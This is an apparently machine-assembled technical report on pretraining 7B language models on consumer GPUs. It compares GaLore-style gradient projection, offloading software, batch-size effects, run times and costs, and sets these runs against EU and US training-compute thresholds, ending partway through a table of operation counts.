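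Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters*, tested GaLore under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained a 1.3B model on 10 billion tokens from another dataset, using gradient accumulation and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Full training reached a perplexity of 12.44, GaLore 13.62 and Q-GaLore 15.23. GaLore's loss was about 0.09 higher than full training's, a much larger gap than the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues found at a similar size.

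The learning rate may explain some of this. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues give a peak rate of 0.0004, whereas GaLore's own settings amount to 0.0025 for most matrices, and a higher rate might have helped GaLore. Neither group went beyond 1.3 billion parameters or 13 billion tokens, so their results don't contradict the near-tie after 500 billion tokens. They do suggest that on a short run, saving memory with GaLore lowers the model's quality.

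One of their findings could help someone with a single card. Random projectors, which need no SVD, did almost as well as GaLore's at 1.3 billion parameters (13.88 against 13.62) and better at 200 million (20.57 against 21.34). But Su et al. and Zhu et al. had both found that random projectors made GaLore perform much worse. The experiments differ in data, sequence length and learning rate, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

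### From 512 sequences to one

*GaLore* reports 22.0 GB of memory use when processing one sequence of 256 tokens, but the training run that produced its perplexity figures used 512 sequences per update. With activation checkpointing, a 24 GB card can process up to 16 sequences at once, or 1/32 of that batch.

If one card updates the weights after every batch it can hold, the run changes considerably:

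| Sequences per update | Tokens per update | Updates for 19.7 billion tokens | Relative gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 131,072 | 150,000 | 1 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 4.8 million | 5.7 |
| 1 | 256 | 77 million | 22.6 |

The last column follows from the gradient being an average over examples. If the sequences are independent, the gradient's random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so the error with 16 sequences is √32, or about 5.7, times as large as with 512.

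Gradient noise is a particular problem for GaLore because it also computes its projector from the gradient. When the gradient is noisy, some of the projector's directions are specific to the few sequences in that batch and are of little use for later updates.

A batch of 256 tokens imposes a stricter limit. Each token contributes one column vector times one row vector to a matrix's gradient, so the batch's gradient has rank 256 at most. (Zhao and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs.) A projector of rank 1,024 needs 1,024 directions, but the SVD can find at most 256. It fills the other 768 places with arbitrary directions or rounding errors, which would leave three-quarters of the projector close to random. The memory measurement is still valid, since an array takes the same space whatever it contains. But a GaLore run with that batch size and rank would use a different algorithm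 from the run that reached 14.65.

This limit doesn't apply at a batch size of 4,096 tokens, though the extra noise remains. None of the four papers reports a 7B run with a batch that small.

Several cards could restore the large batch. Zhao and colleagues used 64 GPUs, each processing 2,048 tokens per update, which fits on a 24 GB card with checkpointing. Sixty-four gaming cards, each with a full copy of the model, could in principle do the same if they averaged their gradients before every update. Zhao and colleagues suggest this kind of data parallelism, which needs much less communication than splitting one model across cards. It would make GaLore useful to people with many cheap cards, but it would not be pretraining on a single card.

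### Why per-layer updates rule out gradient accumulation

With gradient accumulation, the GPU would add up the gradients of 32 batches of 16 sequences before the optimizer changed the weights. The result is the same as for one batch of 512 sequences, apart from rounding, because all 32 gradients are computed with the same weights.

Per-layer updates discard each layer's gradient immediately, so the next batch has no running sum to add to. They also change the weights during the first backward pass, so the second batch runs through an already updated model. After 32 batches, the GPU has made 32 small, noisy updates instead of the one that accumulation would have made.

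Keeping the sum would take back the 13.5 GB that per-layer updates free, and GaLore would no longer fit on a 24 GB card.

Per-layer updates do allow gradients to be summed across GPUs. All the GPUs reach a given layer at about the same time, so they can combine their gradients for it, update it and move on. Su and colleagues built this into GaLore 2. A single card would have to sum gradients over successive passes, and it has no room to store the running total.

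Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues decided against per-layer updates for a related reason. They note that the technique isn't standard in language-model training because it can restrict sequence length, citing GaLore's 256-token sequences as an example. A card that can hold 4,096 tokens fits sixteen 256-token sequences but only two 2,048-token sequences, and the smaller batch gives a noisier gradient.

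### Accumulating the compressed gradient

GaLore allows a cheaper sum. Its optimizer only needs the compressed gradient, and compressing is a matrix multiplication, so the order of adding and compressing doesn't matter:

Pᵀ(G₁ + G₂ + … + G₃₂) = PᵀG₁ + PᵀG₂ + … + PᵀG₃₂

In the method Su and colleagues describe, the GPU compresses each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, adds the result to a small running sum and discards the original. At rank 1,024, the running sum takes an estimated 3.7 GB, including 3.2 GB for the projected matrices. This total is a little over a quarter of what ordinary accumulation takes, but it is still too much for the single-card setup in the *GaLore* repository, which leaves only 1.3 to 3 GB free, depending on which definition of a gigabyte its memory figure uses.

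Halving the rank would make room. So would processing fewer sequences at a time, since gradient accumulation can keep the total batch size the same. With four sequences instead of sixteen, activations and logits shrink from 2.4 GB to 0.6 GB, and the whole run needs about 25.0 GB of the card's 25.8 GB. That might work on a machine with no monitor attached, but a small amount of fragmentation could make it run out of memory.

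At each refresh, the GPU needs the new projector before it can start the compressed sum, so the projector would normally come from the first small batch rather than all 512 sequences. The optimizer would then receive an accurate gradient compressed by a projector based on a noisy one. None of the 7B runs tested this, but it might matter little, since Q-GaLore's projectors worked well with only four bits per number.

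Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues provide another route. They prove that GaLore is equivalent to training an add-on matrix. Between two refreshes, the weights can be written as

W = W₀ + PA

where W₀ and P stay fixed, and A starts at zero and has r rows. The gradient for A is PᵀG, the same compressed gradient that GaLore gives to Adam, so training A produces the same weights. (AdamW's weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, needs a small correction.) Because A is the only part being trained, standard software automatically accumulates gradients at the smaller size.

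Storing A takes another 3.2 GB, but W₀ doesn't change between refreshes and can be stored in INT8, which saves about 6.5 GB. By the same count, a 7B run with accumulation and sixteen sequences at a time would need about 23 GB, with extra multiplications in every pass. INT8 weights barely affected this version of GaLore in the 1.3B test, where it reached 13.65 instead of 13.62. This looks like the most promising way to reproduce the cluster's batch size on a 24 GB card, although the evidence only covers models up to 1.3 billion parameters.

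APOLLO can't use either method. It computes its step sizes from the compressed gradient but multiplies them by the full gradient, so it would have to accumulate all 13.5 GB of the full gradient. With INT8 weights, APOLLO-Mini would then need about 25 GB to process sixteen sequences at a time. That just fits on a 24 GB card, but it is about twice the capacity of the 12 GB card in the paper's claim.

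### Training with very small batches

Another option is to train with small batches. Marek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* that gradient accumulation is wasteful on a single device, because accumulating 32 batches takes as much arithmetic as 32 separate updates but changes the weights only once. They trained language models with batches as small as one sequence and found that these runs were stable and did at least as well as large-batch runs for the same computation.

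The settings have to change, however. People usually lower the learning rate for small batches and leave Adam's other settings alone. Marek and colleagues found that β₂, which controls how quickly V forgets old gradients, must change too. They recommend keeping V's memory constant in tokens instead of updates. If the batch shrinks from B to b tokens, the new value is

β₂(new) = β₂(old)^(b/B)

With β₂ = 0.999, V averages over roughly the last thousand updates. That is 131 million tokens at 131,072 tokens per update, but only four million at 4,096. The smaller sample makes the average noisy, along with the step sizes that depend on it. The rule gives β₂ = 0.999^(1/32), or about 0.99997, which brings the average back to 131 million tokens.

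The same reasoning applies to GaLore's refresh interval. On the cluster, the interval was 200 updates, which covered 26 million tokens. Covering as many tokens at 4,096 per update takes about 6,400 updates. Refreshing at that interval would also bring the SVD overhead back to about its large-batch level.

Marek and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without gradient projection, so applying their results to a 7B GaLore run on one card extrapolates in both size and method. Rounding is a particular concern. With β₂ at 0.99997, each update moves V only about 0.003% of the way to the latest squared gradient, while neighbouring BF16 values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If V were stored in BF16 with ordinary rounding, it could never fall, and it would rise only when a squared gradient was at least 60 times its current value. Topollai and Choromanska found that most updates to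 V are already lost at the usual β₂ of 0.999. The 8-bit averages that GaLore needs to fit on the card would have the same problem.

Storing V in 32-bit numbers would solve the problem, but for GaLore at rank 1,024 this takes 6.5 GB instead of 1.6 GB, and a 24 GB card doesn't have room for the difference. Stochastic rounding or a lower rank might be enough. APOLLO-Mini's averages for the projected matrices are so small that storing them in 32 bits takes almost no extra memory.

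Marek and colleagues found that plain SGD, even without momentum, can train language models well if the batch is small enough. With small batches, the learning rate is lower and the noise averages out over many updates. APOLLO also lacks momentum, which looks risky when the gradient is noisy. This finding makes a small-batch APOLLO run more plausible than it would seem from the noise figures alone.

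If SGD does work at seven billion parameters, a 24 GB card may not need gradient projection at all. SGD without momentum stores no optimizer state, so with per-layer updates and a small token batch, training a 7B model in BF16 would take about 16 GB. But near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, and ordinary rounding erases any update smaller than half of that. Small batches need small updates, so such a run would probably need the stochastic rounding that Q-GaLore uses.

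## Speed and duration on real consumer cards

A single card can use large batches if the gradients and optimizer state are kept in the computer's main memory. LLMQ, the training software that Schultheis and Alistarh released in December 2025, does this and runs ordinary AdamW without gradient projection. Its published speeds are for about 500,000 tokens per update, nearly four times as many as in GaLore's cluster run.

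| Hardware, training a 7B model | BF16 (tokens per second) | FP8 (tokens per second) | Share of peak speed in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 900 | 1,400 | 70% |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB shared | 1,700 | 2,400 | 47% |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 2,700 | 4,300 | 61% |
| Four RTX 4090s | 10,900 | 16,500 | 58% |

A 4090 can multiply matrices in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, twice as fast as in BF16, but using FP8 sped up the whole training step by only 59%. The gain is smaller because LLMQ leaves attention and the output layer in BF16 and has to rescale each matrix to fit FP8's narrow range before converting it.

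The last column compares each speed with the speed the hardware would reach if it did only arithmetic, at its advertised rate. For one 4090, that maximum is about 7,000 tokens per second, so better software could speed up FP8 training by at most a factor of 1.6.

### How the model fits without projection

A 7B model's BF16 weights and gradients take 28 GB, more than either gaming card holds. LLMQ makes room in several ways:

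- It uses activation checkpointing and moves the vectors that pass between layers to main memory.
- It computes the logits in slices and finishes the forward and backward pass for one slice before starting the next, so the full array never exists. It also slices attention's backward pass, which needs a large temporary workspace.
- It keeps Adam's averages in main memory in BF16, with stochastic rounding, alongside a BF16 master copy of the weights.
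- It keeps the FP8 weights in main memory too and copies them to the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU has room for two layers, one in use and one arriving.
- On the 16 GB card, it also moves the gradients to main memory. On the 4090, they stay on the GPU.

Schultheis and Alistarh say that training with a 16 GB card takes 54 GB of main memory: 42 GB for the averages and master weights, 7 GB for the FP8 weights and 5 GB for the vectors between layers. This doesn't seem to include the gradients, which would take up to 14 GB more. The total could then reach 68 GB, too much for a PC with 64 GB.

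LLMQ reserves all its memory at startup. A run that gets through its first step will therefore not fail later because of fragmentation.

### Why the transfers cost so little time

Main memory is slow to reach from the GPU, so offloading works well only if the GPU can compute while data is moving. In Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, the condition for each layer is roughly

layer size / connection speed ≤ computing time of the neighbouring layer

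One layer of LLaMA 7B takes 0.40 GB in BF16. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives about 26 GB per second as the practical speed of a PCIe 4.0 connection, the type the 4090 uses, so copying a layer takes about 16 milliseconds. At LLMQ's BF16 speed, the 4090 needs about 3.5 microseconds per token for a layer's forward pass. A batch of about 4,500 tokens therefore keeps the GPU busy until the next layer arrives. With FP8 weights, the copy and compute times both roughly halve, so the required batch size stays about the same.

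Offloading frees memory for larger batches, which keep the GPU computing long enough that the transfers add no time. LLMQ processes 16 sequences at a time on the 4090 and 32 on the 5060 Ti. The 5060 Ti offloads more but still gets closer to its peak speed. Its connection is as fast as the 4090's, but it computes at only a third of the speed, so each transfer has more time to finish.

Updating the weights requires more traffic, because the averages and master weights have to move to the GPU and back. Moving 42 GB takes about 1.6 seconds each way. This adds little time with 500,000 tokens per update, because the GPU computes for nearly two minutes between updates. With only 4,096 tokens, the transfer would take longer than the computation. Offloading therefore works best with large batches, which GaLore's single-card setup rules out.

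### What Schultheis and Alistarh trained

Schultheis and Alistarh measured training speed for a 7B model but did not pretrain one. The largest model they pretrained has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on four 4090s with 10 billion tokens, once in BF16 and twice in FP8 with different settings. They then trained it with 30 billion tokens in FP8 only. At the measured speed of 71,000 tokens per second, the longer run would take about five days.

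In the 10-billion-token test, the loss stayed close to BF16's when LLMQ used the more precise of two FP8 formats throughout. The loss was slightly worse when part of the backward pass used the other format, which covers a wider range with less precision. Schultheis and Alistarh warn that low-precision training sometimes works in short runs but breaks down in longer ones. They don't expect people to train with LLMQ on much more than the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per weight under a guideline from a 2022 DeepMind paper.

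Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a single card, with two passes over a set of school maths problems, took about 30 minutes on a 4090 and 90 minutes on a 5060 Ti. It raised the model's score from 6% to about 36% with no worked examples in the prompt. This shows that the software can train a model of this size correctly, but not how well a 7B model would learn from random weights over several months.

### How long a full run would take

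At 4,300 tokens per second, one 4090 processes 372 million tokens a day. The next table uses the FP8 speeds and assumes the computer never stops.

| Tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight | One 5060 Ti | One 4090 | Four 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7 | 3 | 163 days | 53 days | 14 days |
| 140 | 20 | 3.2 years | 1 year | 98 days |
| 500 | 71 | 11 years | 3.7 years | 351 days |
| 2,000 | 286 | 45 years | 15 years | 3.8 years |
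| 15,000 | 2,143 | 340 years | 111 years | 29 years |

The first row matches the length of GaLore's 7B training run, and the third matches the length of GaLore 2's run. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so the last two rows show what it would take to match the training of well-known models of about this size.

Repeating GaLore's original experiment on one card would take under two months. A year would be enough to train on 20 tokens per weight, which should give a much better model, though one with far less training than Llama 2. Training on more tokens would take longer than most people would keep a gaming card running.

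These speeds are for LLMQ, and GaLore's speed on a 4090 is less certain. In the 2024 slides *Memory-Efficient LLM Training*, Zhao estimates that one 4090 would take three months "to fully pre-train a LLaMA 7B model on C4", and adds that the job needs several 4090s. Processing 19.7 billion tokens in three months requires about 2,500 tokens per second, close to LLMQ's BF16 speed, so the estimate is reasonable for that amount of text. At the same speed, 140 billion tokens would take about 21 months. Another slide lists the final perplexity of 14.65 under the heading "single RTX 4090", although that result came from the 64-GPU run.

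The slower RTX 3090 would need much longer. FEDML's GaLore test on that card took ten hours for 200 steps. At that rate, the full 150,000 steps would take 312 days. If each step covered 512 sequences, as the command in the GaLore repository specifies, the card processed about 730 tokens per second. Yuan and colleagues measured 768 tokens per second for a 7B model on a 3090 with *MegaTrain*, which offloads the full optimizer state. The tests used different sequence lengths, but their results don't suggest that GaLore's projection is faster than offloading.

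### What it would cost

A 4090 draws up to 450 watts, or 10.8 kWh a day. *Asuka-FM* (2026), which describes an image generator trained on one 4090, gives a cost of $49.17 for 149 hours, which suggests a rent of about $0.33 per hour.

| Tokens (billions) | Card-hours on a 4090 | Electricity for the card (kWh) | Electricity at $0.15 per kWh | Rent at $0.33 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7 | 1,270 | 570 | $86 | $420 |
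| 140 | 9,040 | 4,070 | $610 | $3,000 |
| 500 | 32,300 | 14,500 | $2,200 | $10,700 |
| 2,000 | 129,000 | 58,000 | $8,700 | $43,000 |
| 15,000 | 969,000 | 436,000 | $65,000 | $320,000 |

The electricity price is an assumption, and the rest of the computer would add to the bill, but electricity is still cheap compared with the hardware. A 4090 bought for $2,000 in late 2025 and a year of electricity would together cost about $2,600, slightly less than the rent, and the buyer would still own the card.

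Renting can also shorten the wait, because ten cards for one month cost about the same as one card for ten months. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 rental price of $4.00 per hour for an H200, the data-centre GPU that succeeded the H100. Eight H200s running at half their BF16 peak would process 140 billion tokens in about 18 days for $13,600. Using FP8 would reduce both the time and the price. The 4090s would probably still be cheaper, but someone who needs the model within a month would have good reason to pay more.

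### Could Q-GaLore's experiments have run on one card?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that Q-GaLore let them run their pretraining experiments on a single RTX 4060 Ti. LLMQ's timings on the RTX 5060 Ti can be used to check this claim, because that card is the 4060 Ti's successor and also comes with 16 GB of memory.

Q-GaLore stores its weights in INT8 but computes in BF16, so the relevant speed is 900 tokens per second. The published 7B result comes after 40,000 steps, or 5.2 billion tokens, which would take 67 days at that speed. The planned 150,000 steps would take about 253 days. Actual training would take longer, since the 4060 Ti is an older card and Q-GaLore also spends time on SVDs and on converting its weights.

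About four months passed between the GaLore and Q-GaLore papers, so a 67-day run was possible. But Zhang and colleagues would almost certainly have needed more than one card for their full set of experiments. Training a one-billion-parameter model on the usual 13.1 billion tokens would have taken roughly another month on the same card, and they also trained several smaller models and variants.

The instructions in the code repository suggest a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues list 15.26 GB of memory for a single-GPU run with 16 sequences at a time and activation checkpointing, "tested on a single A6000 GPU". The A6000 has 48 GB, but the 15.26 GB figure covers a working training setup, including activations, so a 7B run should also fit on a 4060 Ti. The statement probably means only that it would fit. Neither the paper nor the instructions show that the 7B run took place on a 4060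 Ti.

### Offloading before and after LLMQ

Offloading is older than gradient projection. ZeRO-Offload appeared in 2021 and, according to Yang and Wen's *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), pioneered moving the gradients and optimizer state to main memory. ZeRO-Infinity soon extended the idea to solid-state drives (SSDs).

ZeRO-Offload also moved the optimizer step to the CPU. Adam does only a few operations per weight but has to read and write several numbers for each one, so the GPU's computing speed helps little. For each weight, the GPU sends the CPU a two-byte gradient and receives a two-byte updated weight. Adam's averages, which take eight bytes per weight in 32-bit numbers, stay in the CPU's memory. However, the GPU sits idle until the CPU has finished.

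LOMO, the 2023 fine-tuning method from Lv and colleagues, combined per-layer updates with SGD. GaLore kept the per-layer updates but replaced SGD with a compressed form of Adam.

A 7B model could train on a 24 GB card without GaLore. Yang and Wen found that ZeRO-Offload handles models of up to eight billion parameters on a 4090. Schultheis and Alistarh timed LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning package that uses the ZeRO software for offloading, at 2,500 tokens per second on a 7B model. That is only 7% below LLMQ's BF16 speed. GaLore's claim to be first depends on the condition, stated in its abstract, that it uses no offloading.

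Systems from 2026 mainly reduce the time the GPU spends waiting. Yang and Wen's software, SlideFormer, has the CPU update one layer while the GPU computes the gradient of the next. For a 14B model on a 4090 with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the backward pass takes 340 milliseconds per layer, while sending the gradient and updating the weights takes 220, so the GPU doesn't have to wait. With 16 sequences, the backward pass takes only 170 milliseconds per layer, so the GPU waits a little but is still busy 93% of the time.

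With 256 GB of main memory, SlideFormer can fine-tune models of up to 24 billion parameters on a 4090 with no loss of speed, and models of up to 90 billion if it also uses SSDs. Moving data to SSDs cuts main memory use by 60 to 80% but slows training by 30 to 50%.

*MegaTrain* goes further and keeps the whole model in main memory. The GPU receives each layer, uses it and discards it, so the GPU memory needed depends on the size of one layer rather than the number of layers. Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers, or from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, while the GPU memory set aside for layers stayed at 3.83 GB. The system loads the next layer while the GPU computes the current one, and throughput fell by 31% when they turned this off.

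Main memory then becomes the limit. With BF16 weights and gradients and 32-bit optimizer averages, each weight needs 12 bytes, so a model with 120 billion parameters needs 1.44 TB. Yuan and colleagues trained a model of that size on a single H200 in a server with 1.5 TB of main memory. On a 3090, they ran a 14B model at 341 tokens per second. They list 56.7 GB of main memory for the 7B model on that card, but 12 bytes per weight would require 91 GB, so the measurement may leave out part of the optimizer state.

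Pretraining such models on one GPU is still impractical. Yuan and colleagues tested *MegaTrain* by timing it and by fine-tuning 7B and 14B models on maths problems, where it matched the accuracy of standard software. They report about 250 trillion operations per second for a 32B model on a GH200, a data-centre chip with a very fast link between CPU and GPU. At that speed, about 1,300 tokens per second, training the model on 20 tokens per weight would take more than 15 years.

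Unified memory, as in the DGX Spark, avoids transfers between CPU and GPU memory. But the GPU has no faster memory of its own, so operations that mainly move data run at the speed of the shared memory. The Spark would take 1.8 years to process 140 billion tokens, compared with one year for the 4090.

### Models people have finished on consumer cards

The largest completed run here produced Puro-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They trained it from random weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s for 10.4 days and then 96 for another 7.2 days. Across 15 tests of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge, it scored higher on average than Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2-1.5B and came close to that model's successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

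| Completed model | Hardware | Training text or data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, language | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 1.4 trillion tokens | 17.6 days |
| LLMQ's 1.5B test model, language | Four RTX 4090s | 30 billion tokens | About 5 days (estimated) |
| Asuka-FM, text-to-image | One RTX 4090 | Images | 6.2 days |

Without gradient projection, Luo and colleagues trained mostly in FP8 and spread the optimizer state across the cards, which was important for fitting even a 2B model's training state into 32 GB per card. The run took 22,514 card-hours, which would take one 5090 about 2.6 years.

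The researchers put the cost at $6,900, or $0.31 per card-hour. They based this on their own hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years, because Nvidia's licence terms restrict public rental of the 5090. The figure excludes data preparation, failed runs and the experiments that led to the final settings, so someone starting without their recipe would have to spend more.

The same amount of computation would train a 7B model on about 390 billion tokens, or more than 50 per weight. So a well-equipped university group could probably pretrain a decent 7B model on gaming cards. It would need dozens of them and fast connections between machines, and the larger model would have to be split across cards or partly offloaded.

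*Asuka-FM* describes an image-generation model trained on one 4090 in a week. Training used only 15.25 GB of the card's memory. The same workload ran about half as fast on an A40, a data-centre card with twice the memory, because the A40 computes more slowly and the extra memory went unused.

None of these projects pretrained a 7B language model on one card. The year of training time was probably a bigger obstacle than memory, since software that makes the model fit has been available for some time. A research group that could wait a year for one experiment could usually rent enough GPUs to finish it in weeks.

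### Which bottleneck each approach removes

| Approach | What it relieves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | Optimizer state on the GPU | Regular SVDs or a substitute for them |
| Per-layer updates | Gradients on the GPU | An update after every batch, or a compressed running sum |
| INT8 weights | Weights on the GPU | Stochastic rounding and some loss of quality |
| Offloading | Weights, gradients and optimizer state on the GPU | At least 54 GB of main memory and several thousand tokens at a time |
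| Unified memory | The separate limit on GPU memory | Accepting slower memory |
| FP8 arithmetic | Part of the computing time | A recent card |
| More cards | Running time | Money and fast connections |

For a 7B model on a PC with plenty of main memory, offloading looks better than gradient projection. It keeps the standard optimizer, allows large batches, and slows training only slightly. Projection is still useful on a PC with 16 or 32 GB of main memory, where LLMQ's data would not fit. The two can also work together. Schultheis and Alistarh note that optimizers with a smaller state, including GaLore, could reduce the main memory that offloading needs.

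Only FP8 and additional cards shorten the computation itself. Even at the 4090's full advertised speed, training on 140 billion tokens would take about 230 days in FP8. Four-bit arithmetic could reduce that on newer cards, since Luo and colleagues list the 5090's peak 4-bit speed as four times its FP8 speed. But they trained Puro-2B in FP8, so their run doesn't show how much of that speedup a full pretraining run could achieve.

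## Where such runs stand against legal compute thresholds

An RTX 4090 training a 7B model nonstop for a year performs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lowest threshold that now applies to language models, set in guidance on the EU's AI Act, is 10²³ FLOP, about 17 times as much. The thresholds for the heaviest duties are 100 to 1,000 times higher than that. Fitting the model into the card's memory does not narrow these gaps, because the thresholds are based only on the amount of computation.

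### Why legislators count operations

Legislators want to regulate the few developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, preferably before release, and leave everyone else alone. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they need an indirect measure of its abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best one available. Models trained with more compute predict text better and are usually more capable. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it afterwards without seeing how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers almost automatically.

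In Heim and Koessler's example, one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP). At that rate, GaLore's 7B run, at 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would take one A100 a little over four weeks.

The European Commission (2025) adds in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, so the law needs only one threshold. The headlines about single-GPU training mention only the seven billion parameters. The parameter count largely determines whether a model fits in memory, but the model's legal position depends equally on the number of training tokens.

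### The thresholds in December 2026

| FLOP | Source | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Commission guidelines on the AI Act | The model probably counts as general-purpose | In use |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, Article 51 | A presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Duties for frontier developers | In force |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Duties for frontier developers | From January 2027 |
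| 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in 2025 |

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

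The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this figure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

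The Commission could still change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

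The 10²³ figure has a weaker legal status because it comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act but don't bind providers or courts. Under the guidelines, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech doesn't count, and an unusually capable model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could.

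The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release, so a private experiment on a gaming card would be outside the rules whatever its FLOP total.

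The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ because universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the reference models below that level purely for research, and it didn't consider these models typical of those the Act should cover.

In the United States, state laws set the thresholds in force. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect to bring it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same revenue figure for the duty to publish a framework. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which probably covers the same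 models. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.

The federal order came first, in October 2023. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, gives the order's thresholds as 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected concern that smaller, specialised models might help people make biological weapons. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The revocation removed the biological threshold.

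### Where the runs fall

The next table shows training compute, calculated at six operations per weight per token, for the runs in earlier sections, two Meta models and one of the Commission's examples.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | FLOP | Share of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-GaLore, 7B | 5.2 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| GaLore, 7B | 19.7 | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.8% |
| 7B model at 20 tokens per weight | 140 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 6% |
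| Puro-2B | 1,400 | 1.7 × 10²² | 17% |
| GaLore 2, 7B | 500 | 2.1 × 10²² | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,000 | 8.4 × 10²² | 84% |
| Commission's "Model C", 0.6B | 36,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 130% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 720% |

None of the gradient-projection runs comes near even the lowest legal threshold, including GaLore 2, which used 256 H100s. GaLore 2 and Puro-2B would both have exceeded the lower figure in the Commission's draft.

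Model C shows that the threshold has little to do with memory. It has 600 million parameters, so its weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 5 GB in BF16, and it would train on almost any recent gaming card without special methods. Yet its developer used about 160 times as much compute as Zhao and colleagues did for a model more than ten times the size.

A single 4090 gets through 4,300 tokens per second in FP8 with LLMQ, the fastest of the measured setups. That is about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 5.9 × 10²¹ per year. At that speed, and at the rental price of $0.33 per hour, the thresholds lie this far away:

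| Threshold | Tokens needed for a 7B model | Time on one RTX 4090 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.4 trillion | 17 years | $50,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 240 trillion | 1,700 years | $5 million |
| 10²⁶ | 2,400 trillion | 17,000 years | $50 million |

Even if better software ran the card at its full advertised speed, reaching the threshold of 10²³ operations would take almost ten years. GaLore computes in BF16, and at LLMQ's measured BF16 speed, reaching the threshold would take 27 years.

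The years in the table also give the number of cards that would reach each threshold in one year, if they lost no time to communication. Seventeen cards would reach 10²³, so that threshold is within reach of people with consumer hardware, though not with one card. The 96 RTX 5090s in the last stage of Puro-2B's training could pass it in about two months, at a cost of roughly $42,000 by its developers' accounting. A university group that did this and released the model might become the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The same cluster would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁵.

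Most owners of gaming cards fine-tune existing models, and the Commission has a separate test for fine-tuning. Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3 8B, a third is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 41 years on a 4090. Schultheis and Alistarh's half-hour of fine-tuning on school maths problems took at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent of the compute Meta used to train the base model.

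### What memory savings do to the count

Gradient projection leaves the forward and backward passes as they were, so the main part of the FLOP count stays the same. The methods that make a 7B model fit then add some operations of their own. For GaLore's 19.7 billion tokens, with the projectors refreshed every 200 updates, they add up as follows:

| Operations | 131,072 tokens per update | 4,096 tokens per update |
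|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Activation checkpointing | +33% | +33% |
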